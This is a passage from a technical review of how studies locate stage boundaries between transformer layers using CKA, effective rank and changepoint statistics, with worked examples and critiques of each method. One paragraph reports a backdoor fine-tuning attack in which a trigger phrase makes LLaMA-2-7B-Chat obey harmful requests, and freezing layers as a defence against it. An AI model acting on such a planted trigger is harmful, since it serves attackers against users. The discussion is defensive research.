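Several groups have used these measures to locate the boundaries between a model's stages. Some compute the boundaries with a rule, and some read them off a plot by eye. Others fix them in advance at round fractions of the model's depth, so their boundaries are not evidence that the model changes at those layers.

*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) shows a clear boundary between the second and third of seven steps in a model that reuses its layers in a loop. Activations from the first two steps have a CKA similarity of 0.996 with each other, and those from the last five score at least 0.907 among themselves, but scores between the two groups are only about 0.33 to 0.65. The evidence for boundaries between ordinary layers is much less clear.

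### Layers that differ from their neighbours

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, wanted to predict which layers matter most when a model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a particular task. They gave each layer the average of its CKA with the $k$ layers on either side:

$$\delta^\ell = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{\substack{j=-k \\ j\neq 0}}^{k}\text{CKA}\left(X^{(\ell)}, X^{(\ell+j)}\right)$$

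A low $\delta^\ell$ means that layer $\ell$ differs from its neighbours. The study computed $\delta^\ell$ from the last token's activations on five datasets of instructions, maths problems and general questions. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, it found a shift between layers 8 and 14 on every dataset and little change after layer 15. Other models' $\delta^\ell$ curves had different shapes, even on the same data.

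Liu and colleagues call the layers with the lowest scores "change-point layers". In statistics, a changepoint is a position where a sequence's behaviour changes, and there are tests for whether one exists. Liu and colleagues ran no such test. In their applications they took the five lowest-scoring layers, which can be picked out in any model, whether or not it has stages.

Averaging over neighbours also blurs a boundary's position. The main results use $k=2$. Suppose CKA is 0.98 within a stage and 0.80 across a sharp boundary between layers 11 and 12. Then $\delta$ is 0.89 at layers 11 and 12, 0.935 at layers 10 and 13, and 0.98 elsewhere, so a single boundary produces a dip four layers wide. The shift in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat is wider, which suggests a stretch of faster change or more than one boundary.

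To find out which layers fine-tuning had changed most, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model, restored the original weights in five consecutive layers and measured the test loss. The loss was highest where $\delta$ was lowest. They report 25 rank correlations between the two, for five models on five datasets. Of these, 22 were between −0.70 and −0.97, and the other three were slightly below −0.5.

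In the LLaMA-2-7B base model, which has had no chat training, the correlations were much weaker, from −0.31 to 0.15. Liu and colleagues conclude that the change-point layers are intrinsic to the model's architecture, but architecture alone can't explain the link with fine-tuning, because the base model has the same architecture. Chat training may have created the link.

The correlations may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Each group of five replaced layers shares four with the next group, and neighbouring values of $\delta$ overlap too. Both curves are therefore smooth, and smooth curves correlate strongly by chance more often than independent points do. With $k=1$, which smooths less, the correlations for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat weakened from about −0.84 to −0.70 on one dataset and −0.64 on another, though noisier measurements could also have weakened them.

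A few directions in the activations account for most of the pattern. Liu and colleagues took the top principal components at each layer and used CCA to compare the space they span with the corresponding space at neighbouring layers. The top component alone hardly changed. The scores for the top three followed the CKA curve, with sharp drops at layers 4 and 12 on one of the instruction datasets. With the top ten, the pattern disappeared. Across two LLaMA-2 models and five datasets, the top-three scores had a rank correlation with $\delta$ of at least 0.86 in nine of ten cases. The exception was the 7B model on the Alpaca instruction dataset, where the correlation was 0.41 with the top three components and 0.79 with the top four.

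These components affect what the model writes. When Liu and colleagues removed the top component at layer 12, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat mostly gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions in a different format. When they removed the top three, it also explained why each option was right or wrong. The same removals at layers 6 and 20 didn't affect the final answers. These results don't show that the dip is relevant to a deception monitor, whose signal may lie in other directions.

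They also tested whether freezing layers chosen by $\delta$ protects a model from an attacker who fine-tunes it to obey harmful requests whenever they contain a trigger phrase. After this attack, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat gave fully harmful answers 35.0% of the time. Freezing the five layers with the highest $\delta$ during fine-tuning reduced this to 17.7%, and freezing the five with the lowest reduced it to 9.0%. But since activations change little after layer 15, the highest-scoring layers are probably late ones, and freezing any five middle layers might have worked as well as freezing the lowest-scoring five.

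### Whether fine-tuning confirms a boundary

Liu and colleagues rely on fine-tuning as independent evidence that the change-point layers are special. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, gives reasons to be wary of this evidence. He ran 240 fine-tuning experiments on 15 models and measured how far the activations moved at seven depths. In 189 of 190 runs with standard training, the movement grew towards the output. In GPT-2, 98% of the movement was in the final layer.

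Later layers are closer to the loss and receive larger updates, which might explain the whole pattern. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert} = 0.001$$

If unequal updates were the only cause, the slope should then have vanished. It stayed positive in 10 of 12 small sequential models, where the attention block feeds into the MLP, but in only 2 of 8 small parallel models, where both read the same input. This difference didn't hold up in larger models. When trained on ordinary next-word prediction, the parallel model Pythia went from a slope of zero at 160 million parameters to 0.265 at 1.4 billion, while the sequential model OPT fell from 0.296 to 0.099 over a similar range.

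Billa's peak at the output is compatible with Liu and colleagues' peak in the middle because the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues restored a layer's old weights to see how much the fine-tuned model depends on the new ones. Billa measured movement in the activations, which can accumulate as each altered layer feeds the next, so it might increase toward the output even when every layer's weights change equally. Billa also didn't study instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues didn't control for the size of updates, so their peak may partly reflect which layers received the largest ones.

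Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, found little connection between changes in weights and changes in a model's similarity structure. They compared six base models with versions trained to reason. They computed a coordinate for every layer from the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between many points in each model, then looked for layers whose coordinate had changed. They used a selection rule to choose one span per pair, covering 15–35% of the layers. Across 12 comparisons, the median rank correlation between the change in a layer's coordinate and the change in its weights was −0.014.

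The spans also depended on the input. The spans found with AIME 2024 competition problems overlapped those found with 87 other maths problems in only two of six model pairs, and the spans found with AIME 2025 problems overlapped them in none. Because the spans mark where two models differ, not where one model's stages begin, this result doesn't refute the stability that Liu and colleagues report. It does show that a CKA-based location can change even between two sets of maths problems.

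### Phases read from plots or fixed in advance

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, studied what each layer does to its input. They ran 2,000 Wikipedia sequences through GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. For each layer they estimated the linear map that best turns the activations at one layer into those at the next:

$$T_i = \tilde H_i^{\dagger}\,\tilde H_{i+1}$$

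Here $\tilde H_i$ is the matrix of centred activations at layer $i$, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution. The effective rank of $T_i$ is the number of its singular values above a threshold, which is roughly the number of directions the layer passes on.

In GPT-2, counting layers from 0, the effective rank falls from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then climbs steadily to 756 at layer 11. The fall looks like a stage boundary, but the climb has no obvious step to mark another. RoBERTa, an encoder like BERT, keeps a high rank throughout. *Layer by Layer* (2025) similarly reports that measures of representation quality change markedly in the middle layers of Pythia and Mamba but stay more stable in BERT.

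Fu and colleagues divide the layers into feature extraction, compression and specialisation, mainly from a CKA heatmap. They write that CKA enables automatic identification of the phases, but they describe no algorithm and give no layer numbers for the boundaries, so the division is a reading by eye. They also write in the caption that CKA between adjacent layers peaks at the boundaries, where one would expect a dip. The roles they assign to GPT-2's layers, such as syntax analysis at layers 3 and 4, come from earlier research.

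The fall in rank itself is better supported. It appeared in all 20 bootstrap samples, although Fu and colleagues bootstrapped only the metrics, not the boundaries in the heatmap. Its size depends heavily on the threshold, with layer 3's rank varying from 64 to 507. When they repeated the analysis with a nonlinear kernel, the rank stayed high at every layer. They also recorded activations that had not yet been added to the residual stream, so the change might be less abrupt in the stream itself, where a probe could be reading.

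Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) report three phases in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, using the cosine similarity between adjacent layers. In GPT-2, this similarity is 0.35–0.55 during "encoding", 0.70–0.85 during "elaboration" and 0.60–0.70 during "output preparation". The boundaries are at $\lfloor L/4\rfloor$ and $\lfloor 3L/4\rfloor$ in a model with $L$ layers. Pandey and colleagues present the boundaries' consistency across models as a finding, but the boundaries were set by the same formula in every model, not derived from the activations, and the paper describes no search for the best positions.

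As a control, Pandey and colleagues ran the same prompts through untrained copies of the models. Similarity stayed above 0.92 at every layer, so the lower values in the trained models come from training. The control doesn't test whether the changes occur at a quarter and three quarters of the depth. It also can't rule out that similarity rises after the early layers only because a very large first-token activation appears, as Cárdenas Piepereit found in trained models. Such an activation could affect the results because they averaged over the tokens of prompts only 5 to 15 tokens long.

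Their other measure, curvature, is the angle between one layer's update and the next. It peaks at layers 2–5 in GPT-2, 5–10 in TinyLlama and 5–9 in Qwen2.5. Each range starts at or before the first phase boundary and extends past it. In their discussion, they place a sharp drop in similarity in roughly the same region, but in their results they describe most of that region as stable. One of the paper's figure captions also attributes a ratio to "mock data", so the paper's numbers warrant some caution.

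### Gradual change in 24 models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, fed 2,048 web texts to 24 models with 16 to 80 layers. They compared layers by how many of each text's ten nearest neighbours they shared, but did not draw stage boundaries. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B shared seven of ten neighbours with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B but none with Llama's own layer 30.

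Across whole models, similarity was highest between layers at about the same relative depth, and the best match shifted gradually from bottom to top. The study tested this pattern by cutting each table of scores into blocks and shuffling them, which keeps the resemblance between nearby layers but destroys the diagonal. Every pair of models had a stronger diagonal than expected from the shuffled tables, with a largest p-value of 0.005 for blocks of 5 by 5 layers. The test shows that models share an order, but it cannot show whether the layers form stages, because smooth change would produce the same diagonal.

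Layers didn't line up perfectly by relative depth either. The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B matched almost one to one, and Wolfram and Schein write that the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond this way across models. The middle layers of Llama-3.1-70B, the larger model, matched far fewer layers in Mistral-7B. Layer 16 is halfway through Mistral-7B but only a fifth of the way through Llama-3.1-70B, so a boundary near there would be at very different relative depths in the two models.

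The pattern also depends on the text. The diagonal disappeared when the inputs were strings of random characters. Early and late layers grouped these strings by their last few characters, while middle layers did not and had little in common across models. This looks much more like separate stages than the web-text result does, but it may only mean that early and late layers pick up a superficial feature that matters less in ordinary text.

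### Where the boundaries fall

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) locates stage boundaries using cosine similarity between adjacent layers. It puts the first boundary in Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 2 for the vast majority of tasks and languages. It uses a similarity threshold to find a later boundary, which varies with the task and sometimes doesn't exist.

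Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, compute boundaries from the CKA matrix $M$. Their score for the step from one layer to the next is the distance between the two layers' rows:

$$t_\ell = \lVert M_{\ell+1,:} - M_{\ell,:}\rVert_2$$

Large peaks count as boundaries. In the same models they measured matrix entropy, which is high when the activations spread evenly over many directions.

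| Study | Model (layers) | Measure | Stages | Boundaries by relative depth | How located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat (32) | Average CKA with neighbours | Not named | Shift across 25–44% | Lowest scores, no test |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat (32) | Overlap of top three components | Not named | 12.5% and 37.5% | By eye |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-2 (12) | Effective rank | 3 | 25%, later one unclear | By eye |
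| Pandey and colleagues | GPT-2 (12), Qwen2.5-1.5B (28) | Adjacent cosine similarity | 3 | 25% and 75% | Imposed |
| Pandey and colleagues | TinyLlama (22) | Adjacent cosine similarity | 3 | 23% and 73% | Imposed |
| *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32) | Adjacent cosine similarity | 3 | 6%, later one varies by task | Rule |
| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (36) | Matrix entropy | 3 | 19% and 81% | By eye |
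| Goel and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (36) | CKA row differences | Several | Two large blocks in the middle | Rule |
| Goel and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | CKA row differences | One large block | Near both ends | Rule |
| Wolfram and Schein | 24 models (16–80) | Nearest-neighbour overlap | None | None | No boundary drawn |

Counting layers from 0 instead of 1 can shift a table entry by one layer, or about three percentage points in a 32-layer model. The table omits the four-stage account of Lad and colleagues because that account relies mainly on experiments that alter the layers.

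The positions vary widely, but most rows describe different models, so comparing measures within one model is more informative. Goel and colleagues computed both entropy and CKA for Qwen3-4B. Entropy shows a single middle stage from 19% to 81% of depth, while CKA splits the middle into two large blocks, so at least one CKA boundary has no counterpart in the entropy curve.

In GPT-2, effective rank falls at the same depth as Pandey and colleagues' first boundary. They set that boundary by formula instead of searching for it, so the match is not good evidence for the boundary.

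The measures disagree most about Llama-3.1-8B. Goel and colleagues used CKA on the instruction-tuned model and found that its layers are similar except at the two ends. Wolfram and Schein used the base model and found that the nearest neighbours of its activations keep changing with depth. The difference between the models could matter, but sample size is a likelier explanation for the disagreement. Goel and colleagues averaged their data into 32 rows per layer before computing ordinary CKA. With so few rows, Murphy and colleagues' approximation gives a score of about 0.99 for two unrelated random layers of this width. The inflation would be smaller for real activations, but it could still hide differences between the middle layers. A single row with very large activations could also make those layers look alike.

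*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compares three measures on tasks with symbolic rules: the number of dimensions the activations occupy, CKA between versions of a task that use different words, and probes for the rule. Their curves don't match in every architecture, but all three indicate a region inside the network where the rule is easier to read. The results of these studies are also more consistent in showing that a model's middle layers differ from those at its ends than in where they place the boundaries.

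## Changepoint methods for a short sequence of layers

Changepoint methods calculate where to break an ordered sequence into segments, so the breaks don't have to be judged by eye from a plot. Here the sequence is usually 1 − CKA between each layer and the next, so a high value means the activations change a lot at that step. Statisticians developed these methods for much longer records, such as genomes and climate data, and some of the methods' assumptions fail on a sequence with a few dozen values.

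### Segment costs and penalties

Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, describe the methods they review by three choices: a cost that measures how uneven a segment is, a way of searching for breaks, and a constraint on how many there can be. For a sequence $y_1,\ldots,y_n$ with breaks after positions $\tau_1<\ldots<\tau_m$, and with $\tau_0=0$ and $\tau_{m+1}=n$, the usual task is to minimise

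$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C\left(y_{\tau_{i-1}+1:\tau_i}\right) + \beta m$$

When the goal is to find changes in the average level, $C$ is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean. Adding a break never increases the total of $C$ across segments, so without the penalty $\beta$ the minimum would put every value in its own segment. The penalty is the amount by which each break must reduce that total. If it is too small, the method finds breaks in noise, and if it is too large, it misses real ones.

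*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) gives two standard penalties for likelihood-based costs. Akaike's criterion sets $\beta = 2p$ and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets $\beta = p\log n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters that a break adds and $n$ is the number of values in the sequence. If a break adds a level and a location, then $p = 2$, and the penalties for the 31 values of a 32-layer model are 4 and 6.9. To use these penalties with squared error, the analyst must first divide the error by the noise variance. Estimating that variance at half its true value has the same effect as halving the penalty.

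A minimum segment length prevents the method from treating one odd layer as a stage, but it can also hide a real boundary. For example, with a minimum of four values, no method could find the boundary at layer 2 that *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning* reports in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

A change in the level of this sequence is a change in how fast the activations change, which is not quite what a block in a similarity matrix shows. Two uniform blocks with an abrupt transition between them would give low values with one spike at the transition, and a search for changes in level might miss the spike. A spike and a change in level can also occur together. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports on a 12-layer model that generates text by filling in masked words. CKA averages 0.808 among layers 1–5 and 0.998 among layers 6–12, but only 0.060 between the two groups. The sequence therefore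 has a spike between layers 5 and 6 and a lower level after it than before.

### Searching for the breaks

Binary segmentation finds the best single break in the whole sequence and keeps it if the improvement exceeds the penalty. It then repeats this within each part until no further break meets that condition. Killick and colleagues note that this method is fast but may miss the best overall solution.

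Binary segmentation can miss the pattern that three-stage accounts predict, in which activations change quickly at both ends and slowly in the middle. For example, with the values 0.20, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20, 0.20 and a penalty of 0.02 per break, the squared error is 0.045 with no breaks. The best single break reduces the error to 0.030. That reduction is smaller than the penalty, so binary segmentation stops and reports no breaks. Two breaks would reduce the error to zero for a total penalty of 0.04, which is less than the 0.045 error with no breaks.

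Exact dynamic programming avoids this mistake. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest penalised cost for the first $s$ values, with $F(0)=-\beta$. Wherever the last break $t$ falls, the values before it must themselves be segmented in the best way, so

$$F(s) = \min_{0\le t<s}\left[F(t) + C(y_{t+1:s}) + \beta\right]$$

The algorithm computes $F(1)$, $F(2)$ and so on, records the best $t$ each time, and then traces the breaks back from the end. A 31-value profile has only 496 possible segments, and a 79-value profile from an 80-layer model has 3,160. A similar program finds the best segmentation for a fixed number of breaks. Truong and colleagues also describe a version that lists the several best segmentations, because a break that appears in most of them is more credible.

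PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, is the method that Killick and colleagues introduced. It gives the same answer as the recursion above with less work. If

$$F(t) + C(y_{t+1:s}) \ge F(s)$$

then $t$ can never again be the best last break, and the algorithm drops it. (Some costs need an additional constant on the left.) PELT's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence if the number of breaks grows with it too. That matters for a genome but not for a few dozen layers, where the full recursion is almost instant. Using PELT on a layer profile is therefore no more rigorous than using ordinary dynamic programming.

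Different changepoint methods can place the same change at very different points. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) looked for changepoints across training checkpoints instead of layers, to find when a small model begins to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For nine types of sentence that the model learned late, the average changepoint was training step 20,367 with one method and step 6,994 with another.

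The difference may come partly from how they computed the first method's statistic, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. They used the raw difference between the mean after a candidate break and the mean before it. The standard version, which Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019), in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection*, describe, scales that difference so that noise affects every position equally. For a break after position $t$ it is

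$$\sqrt{\frac{t(n-t)}{n}}\;\left|\bar y_{t+1:n} - \bar y_{1:t}\right|$$

and its square is the reduction in squared error. Without the scaling, noise favours breaks near the ends, where one of the two means rests on few values. In several of Manna and colleagues' sentence types, the raw version put the break at step 28,000 or later, out of 30,800.

### Cutting the similarity matrix into blocks

A profile leaves out most of the similarity matrix. Kernel changepoint detection can use all of it, because its cost needs only the similarity $k(s,t)$ between each pair of positions. For a segment of $n$ positions, Truong and colleagues write the cost as

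$$C = \sum_{t} k(t,t) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s,t} k(s,t)$$

with both sums running over the segment. CKA is a valid choice of $k$ because it is the cosine between two layers' centred tables of input similarities. Each layer has a CKA of 1 with itself, so the cost is $n$ minus the sum of the block's entries divided by $n$. The same dynamic program then finds the best blocks, and a spike between two uniform blocks is no longer a problem.

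Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, use a related algorithm for vision transformers, which process images. Their matrix $S$ holds the average cosine similarity between each token's vectors at two layers. The score of a block from layer $i$ to layer $j$ is its average entry,

$$g(i,j) = \frac{1}{(j-i+1)^2}\sum_{p=i}^{j}\sum_{q=i}^{j} S_{pq}$$

and the best total for dividing the first $j$ layers into $t$ blocks is

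$$D(t,j) = \max_i\left[D(t-1,i) + g(i+1,j)\right]$$

where $i$ may take only values that leave every block at least $m$ layers long. A table of running sums gives each block's total in a fixed number of steps, so the whole search takes time proportional to $kL^2$ for $k$ blocks and $L$ layers. The minimum length is essential here. A single layer has a similarity of 1 with itself, so one-layer blocks would always get a perfect score.

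The analyst chooses the number of blocks, $k$, and the algorithm returns that many whether or not the model has stages. For the 12-layer image model DINOv2 ViT-B, Jacobs and colleagues got a cut after layer 7 for two blocks, a second cut after layer 10 for three, and a third after layer 4 for four. The algorithm can move earlier cuts as $k$ grows, so it is mildly reassuring that these stayed in place.

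Gradual change alone can still produce a cut, and its position depends on the score. Suppose that similarity falls steadily with distance, so that $S_{pq} = 1 - c\,|p-q|$, and divide the $L$ layers into blocks of $n_1$ and $n_2$. The kernel cost is then

$$\frac{c}{3}\left(n_1^2 + n_2^2 - 2\right)$$

which is lowest when the blocks are equal. Jacobs and colleagues' total score is

$$2 - \frac{cL}{3} + \frac{c}{3}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

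which is highest when one block is as short as the rules allow. On the same featureless matrix, one method cuts in the middle and the other near an end. In the second case the scores for different cuts are also nearly equal, so small irregularities would probably decide the position.

Jacobs and colleagues compared their cuts with ten random ones by training a simplified model on each. Their own cuts often did better by more than one standard deviation, but random cuts can be very lopsided, so a sensible division of a smoothly changing network might also beat them.

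### Peaks and elbows

Many studies of language models use simpler rules, such as peak-picking, which places a boundary wherever the change between neighbouring layers is unusually large. Goel and colleagues apply it to row differences. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to a measure that combines 1 − CKA between neighbouring layers with the performance of linguistic probes.

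Peak-picking suits a spike, but peaks are common in noise. In a profile of 31 independent random values, each interior value has a one-in-three chance of being higher than both neighbours, so about ten peaks would appear by chance. The result therefore depends on the minimum height chosen for a peak. Rules about peaks also don't limit the number of boundaries the way a penalty does.

Elbow-finding looks for the point where a curve bends most. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a curve showing how similar the main directions of neighbouring layers are. The curve rises, levels off and falls. The paper's elbow-finding method, Kneedle, finds the point farthest from a straight line between a curve's ends. The study applies Kneedle once to each half of the curve, so it always gets two boundaries. These boundaries shift by one to three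 layers depending on the share of directions the analysis keeps.

Even a smooth curve has an elbow, so finding one doesn't show that anything changes suddenly there. If similarity followed a perfect parabola that peaked halfway through the model, the point farthest from the line joining the endpoints of each half would be at the middle of that half. Kneedle would then place boundaries at exactly 25% and 75% of depth, the same positions that Pandey and colleagues set by formula.

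### A step and a ramp

Squared error can be just as misleading. Compare two profiles of eight values of 1 − CKA:

- Step: 0.20, 0.18, 0.22, 0.20, 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05
- Ramp: 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.14, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06

In the step sequence, the first four values are high because activations change quickly, and the last four are low because they change slowly. The mean of all eight values is 0.125, and the total squared error around it is 0.046. Splitting the sequence after the fourth value gives means of 0.20 and 0.05 and reduces the total squared error to 0.001.

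The ramp falls by the same amount every time. Its squared error is 0.0168 around a single mean of 0.13, and a break in the middle reduces it to 0.004. That is a reduction of 76%, though nothing jumps. More values don't help. For a ramp of any even length $n$, a middle break removes a share

$$\frac{3n^2}{4(n^2-1)}$$

of the squared error, which is always more than 75%. *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014), which introduced a variant of binary segmentation that searches many random stretches of the data, reports the same problem in simulations. On pronounced linear trends, the method found false changepoints, which tended to fall towards the middle of the trend.

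Standard tests don't protect against this. A t-test comparing the two halves of the ramp gives a p-value of about 0.005. A more careful analyst might shuffle the eight values many times, search for the best break each time and count how often the fit is as good as the original. For the ramp, this happens only if the four highest values land in one half, which has a probability of 2/70, or 0.029. The step gets the same p-value. Shuffling destroys the trend along with any jump, so the test can show only that the order of the values isn't random.

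Other comparisons do separate the two profiles:

| | Step | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error with no break | 0.0460 | 0.0168 |
| Break in the middle | 0.0010 | 0.0040 |
| Break one place to either side | 0.0190 | 0.0048 |
| Straight line, no break | 0.0134 | 0 |
| Penalties that give exactly one break | 0.0004–0.045 | 0.0022–0.0128 |

Moving the break by one place makes the fit 19 times worse for the step but only 1.2 times worse for the ramp. The best segmentation also keeps a single break over a more than hundredfold range of penalties for the step, compared with about a sixfold range for the ramp. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) describes how to find the best segmentations over a range of penalties, which makes this check easy. Comparing the fit with that of a straight line is the most informative check, since a straight line fits the ramp perfectly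 and the step badly.

A null model for depth therefore has to allow smooth drift. It could be a straight line or gentle curve for a profile, or a matrix in which similarity depends only on the distance between layers. The analyst can simulate many profiles from the null model, run the entire search on each, and count how often drift alone produces an improvement as large as the observed one. The result depends on how flexible the curve is, because a curve that can bend sharply enough will also fit a real jump.

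### Models that allow drift

A piecewise-linear model detects changes in slope instead of level. *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty* (2017) fits connected straight lines and adds a penalty for each change in slope. With this method, the ramp needs no changepoints, while the step needs two, at the fourth and fifth values, where the line turns down and then levels off. *cpop* (2022) describes a software package that extends this to points with different noise levels, which is useful if CKA is harder to estimate at some layers than at others. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) includes a trend with no changes among its test cases, to see which methods report false ones. Anyone proposing a method for finding stages could run the same test.

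A change in slope may not mark a stage boundary. For example, when a profile falls steadily and then levels off, its layers may not form distinct blocks.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, sets out to compare a straight line, an S-shaped curve and a step, though for the accuracy of linguistic probes at each layer and not for similarity. The comparison uses AICc, a version of Akaike's criterion for small samples, which adds

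$$\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

for a model with $k$ parameters. An S-curve with four parameters and a noise variance pays an extra 10 points on 12 values, but only 2.4 on 31. If the step isn't clearly better, Rahbar treats the data as consistent with either a sudden or a gradual change.

The S-curve's steepness was hard to measure. In 116 of 504 fits (23%), it hit the maximum Rahbar allowed, which makes the curve practically a step. Most of these fits came from heavily corrupted inputs, where the probes were close to chance, so the apparent steps may have been noise. By Rahbar's formula, the curve's main rise takes $4.39/\beta$ layers, where $\beta$ is now the steepness. A steepness above 4.39 makes the rise shorter than the gap between neighbouring layers, and there is no data within that gap to show its shape.

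Drift need not follow a line. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, let the underlying level wander at random between jumps, and let noise carry over from one value to the next:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \epsilon_t,\qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t + \delta_t,\qquad \epsilon_t = \phi\,\epsilon_{t-1} + \nu_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the ordinary drift, with standard deviation $\sigma_\eta$, $\nu_t$ is fresh noise, and $\delta_t$ is zero except at a changepoint. Their method places a changepoint where the estimated level moves by more than $\sigma_\eta\sqrt{\beta}$. With the BIC penalty of 6.9, a jump between layers would have to be at least 2.6 times the typical drift to count as a changepoint. PELT can't fit this model because the cost of each segment depends on the segment before it.

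A standard method found far too many changes in measurements of rock taken down a borehole. Raising its penalty to allow for correlated noise helped, but it still found too many. Romano and colleagues' model gave a much more plausible result. The borehole record had about 4,000 points, whereas a 32-layer language model gives only 31 from which to estimate the drift, the noise and the carry-over. A random walk and strongly correlated noise look much alike over so few points.

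### What makes depth a hard case

A model's depth also limits how far theoretical guarantees apply. Truong and colleagues explain that guarantees for changepoint methods concern sequences that keep getting longer. Even then, the guarantees cover only a break's relative position, and the error in its exact index may never shrink to zero. Researchers can't sample a 32-layer model more finely, and running more prompts makes each of the 31 values more precise without lengthening the sequence.

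The values also depend on one another by construction. The CKA between layers 10 and 11 and the CKA between layers 11 and 12 both use the activations of layer 11, so one odd layer raises two neighbouring values of 1 − CKA. All the values come from the same prompts, so an unusual prompt can affect many of them at once. Methods that assume independent noise may report the resulting run of high values as a stage.

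With enough prompts, even a trivial departure from smoothness becomes statistically significant. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) addresses this by testing whether a slowly varying level stays within a range fixed in advance. To apply this to layers, the analyst would have to decide beforehand how large a change in CKA matters, and nobody yet has a good basis for choosing that threshold for a monitor.

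### Testing a break that the data chose

A p-value is valid only if the analyst picks the test before seeing the data. A changepoint method uses the data to choose the split between layers where the two sides differ most, so an ordinary test at that split will often find a difference even in pure noise.

*Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms* (Hyun, Lin and colleagues, 2018) shows how much correcting for the search can change a p-value. In DNA data from one chromosome, a search for two breaks found one that a separate laboratory method had confirmed and one that it had not. An ordinary t-test gave the false break a p-value of 0.0005. Correcting for the search raised this to 0.050 or 0.027, depending on the assumptions, and neither would be significant at the 5% level after a further correction for testing two breaks.

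Selective inference makes this correction by asking how surprising the difference is among datasets in which the search would have chosen the same break. In Jewell and colleagues' version, the analyst runs the search, finds a break $\hat\tau$ and measures the difference $\phi$ between the means on either side. The next step is to make that difference larger or smaller while holding the rest of the data fixed, and to work out for which values the search would still choose $\hat\tau$. The p-value uses only those values:

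$$p = \Pr\left(|\phi| \ge |\phi_{\text{obs}}| \;\middle|\; \text{the search selects } \hat\tau\right)$$

Holding less of the data fixed makes it easier to detect real changes. Hyun and colleagues also fixed the order in which the breaks appeared and the direction of each change. When Jewell and colleagues dropped those conditions in a simulated example, they detected five more true changes and no more false ones. Carrington and Fearnhead's *Improving Power by Conditioning on Less in Post-selection Inference for Changepoints* (2023) fixes even less and averages over simulated datasets. About ten simulations were enough for a noticeable gain.

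Tests for detected breaks exist for most of the searches above. *Computing Valid p-value for Optimal Changepoint by Selective Inference using Dynamic Programming* (2020) covers exact search, and *TUNE* (2024) gives a test that works with any detection algorithm. *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (2026) also tests breaks when their number was chosen from the data, but its simulation uses 200 observations, 2.5 times the depth of an 80-layer model.

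To distinguish a jump from a ramp, selective inference has to be combined with a model that allows drift. The usual null hypothesis is that the level is constant near the break, or that the averages on either side are equal. Both are false on a ramp, so a valid test can correctly reject them where there is no jump. *Valid Post-Detection Inference for Change Points Identified Using Trend Filtering* (2021) gives p-values and confidence intervals for change points found by trend filtering, a method that can fit connected lines or curves.

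Most of these tests also assume independent, normally distributed noise with a known variance. The 2020 work on exact search suggests estimating the noise from sequences known to have no changepoints. But no trained language model is known to lack stages, and an untrained one may have quite different noise. Resampling the prompts gives the measurement error at each layer, but it doesn't show how irregular a model without stages would be from layer to layer.

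### Held-out prompts and units of resampling

A simpler approach is to find a break with one set of prompts and test it on another, so that the same data isn't used for both. Carrington and Fearnhead consider splitting the data wasteful in ordinary changepoint problems, because each half has fewer points in the sequence. With language models, the analyst can split the prompts and keep every layer in both halves. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports a CKA study with separate discovery and confirmation sets of 4,096 problems each. Across both sets combined, CKA was only 0.038 between layers 16 and 17 but 0.543 between layers 16 and 32, so the sharp drop doesn't simply divide the model into an early stage and a late one.

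Testing on held-out prompts shows whether a break is specific to the prompts used to find it. This test can't distinguish an abrupt change across layers from a gradual one, because a gradual change will also appear on the held-out prompts.

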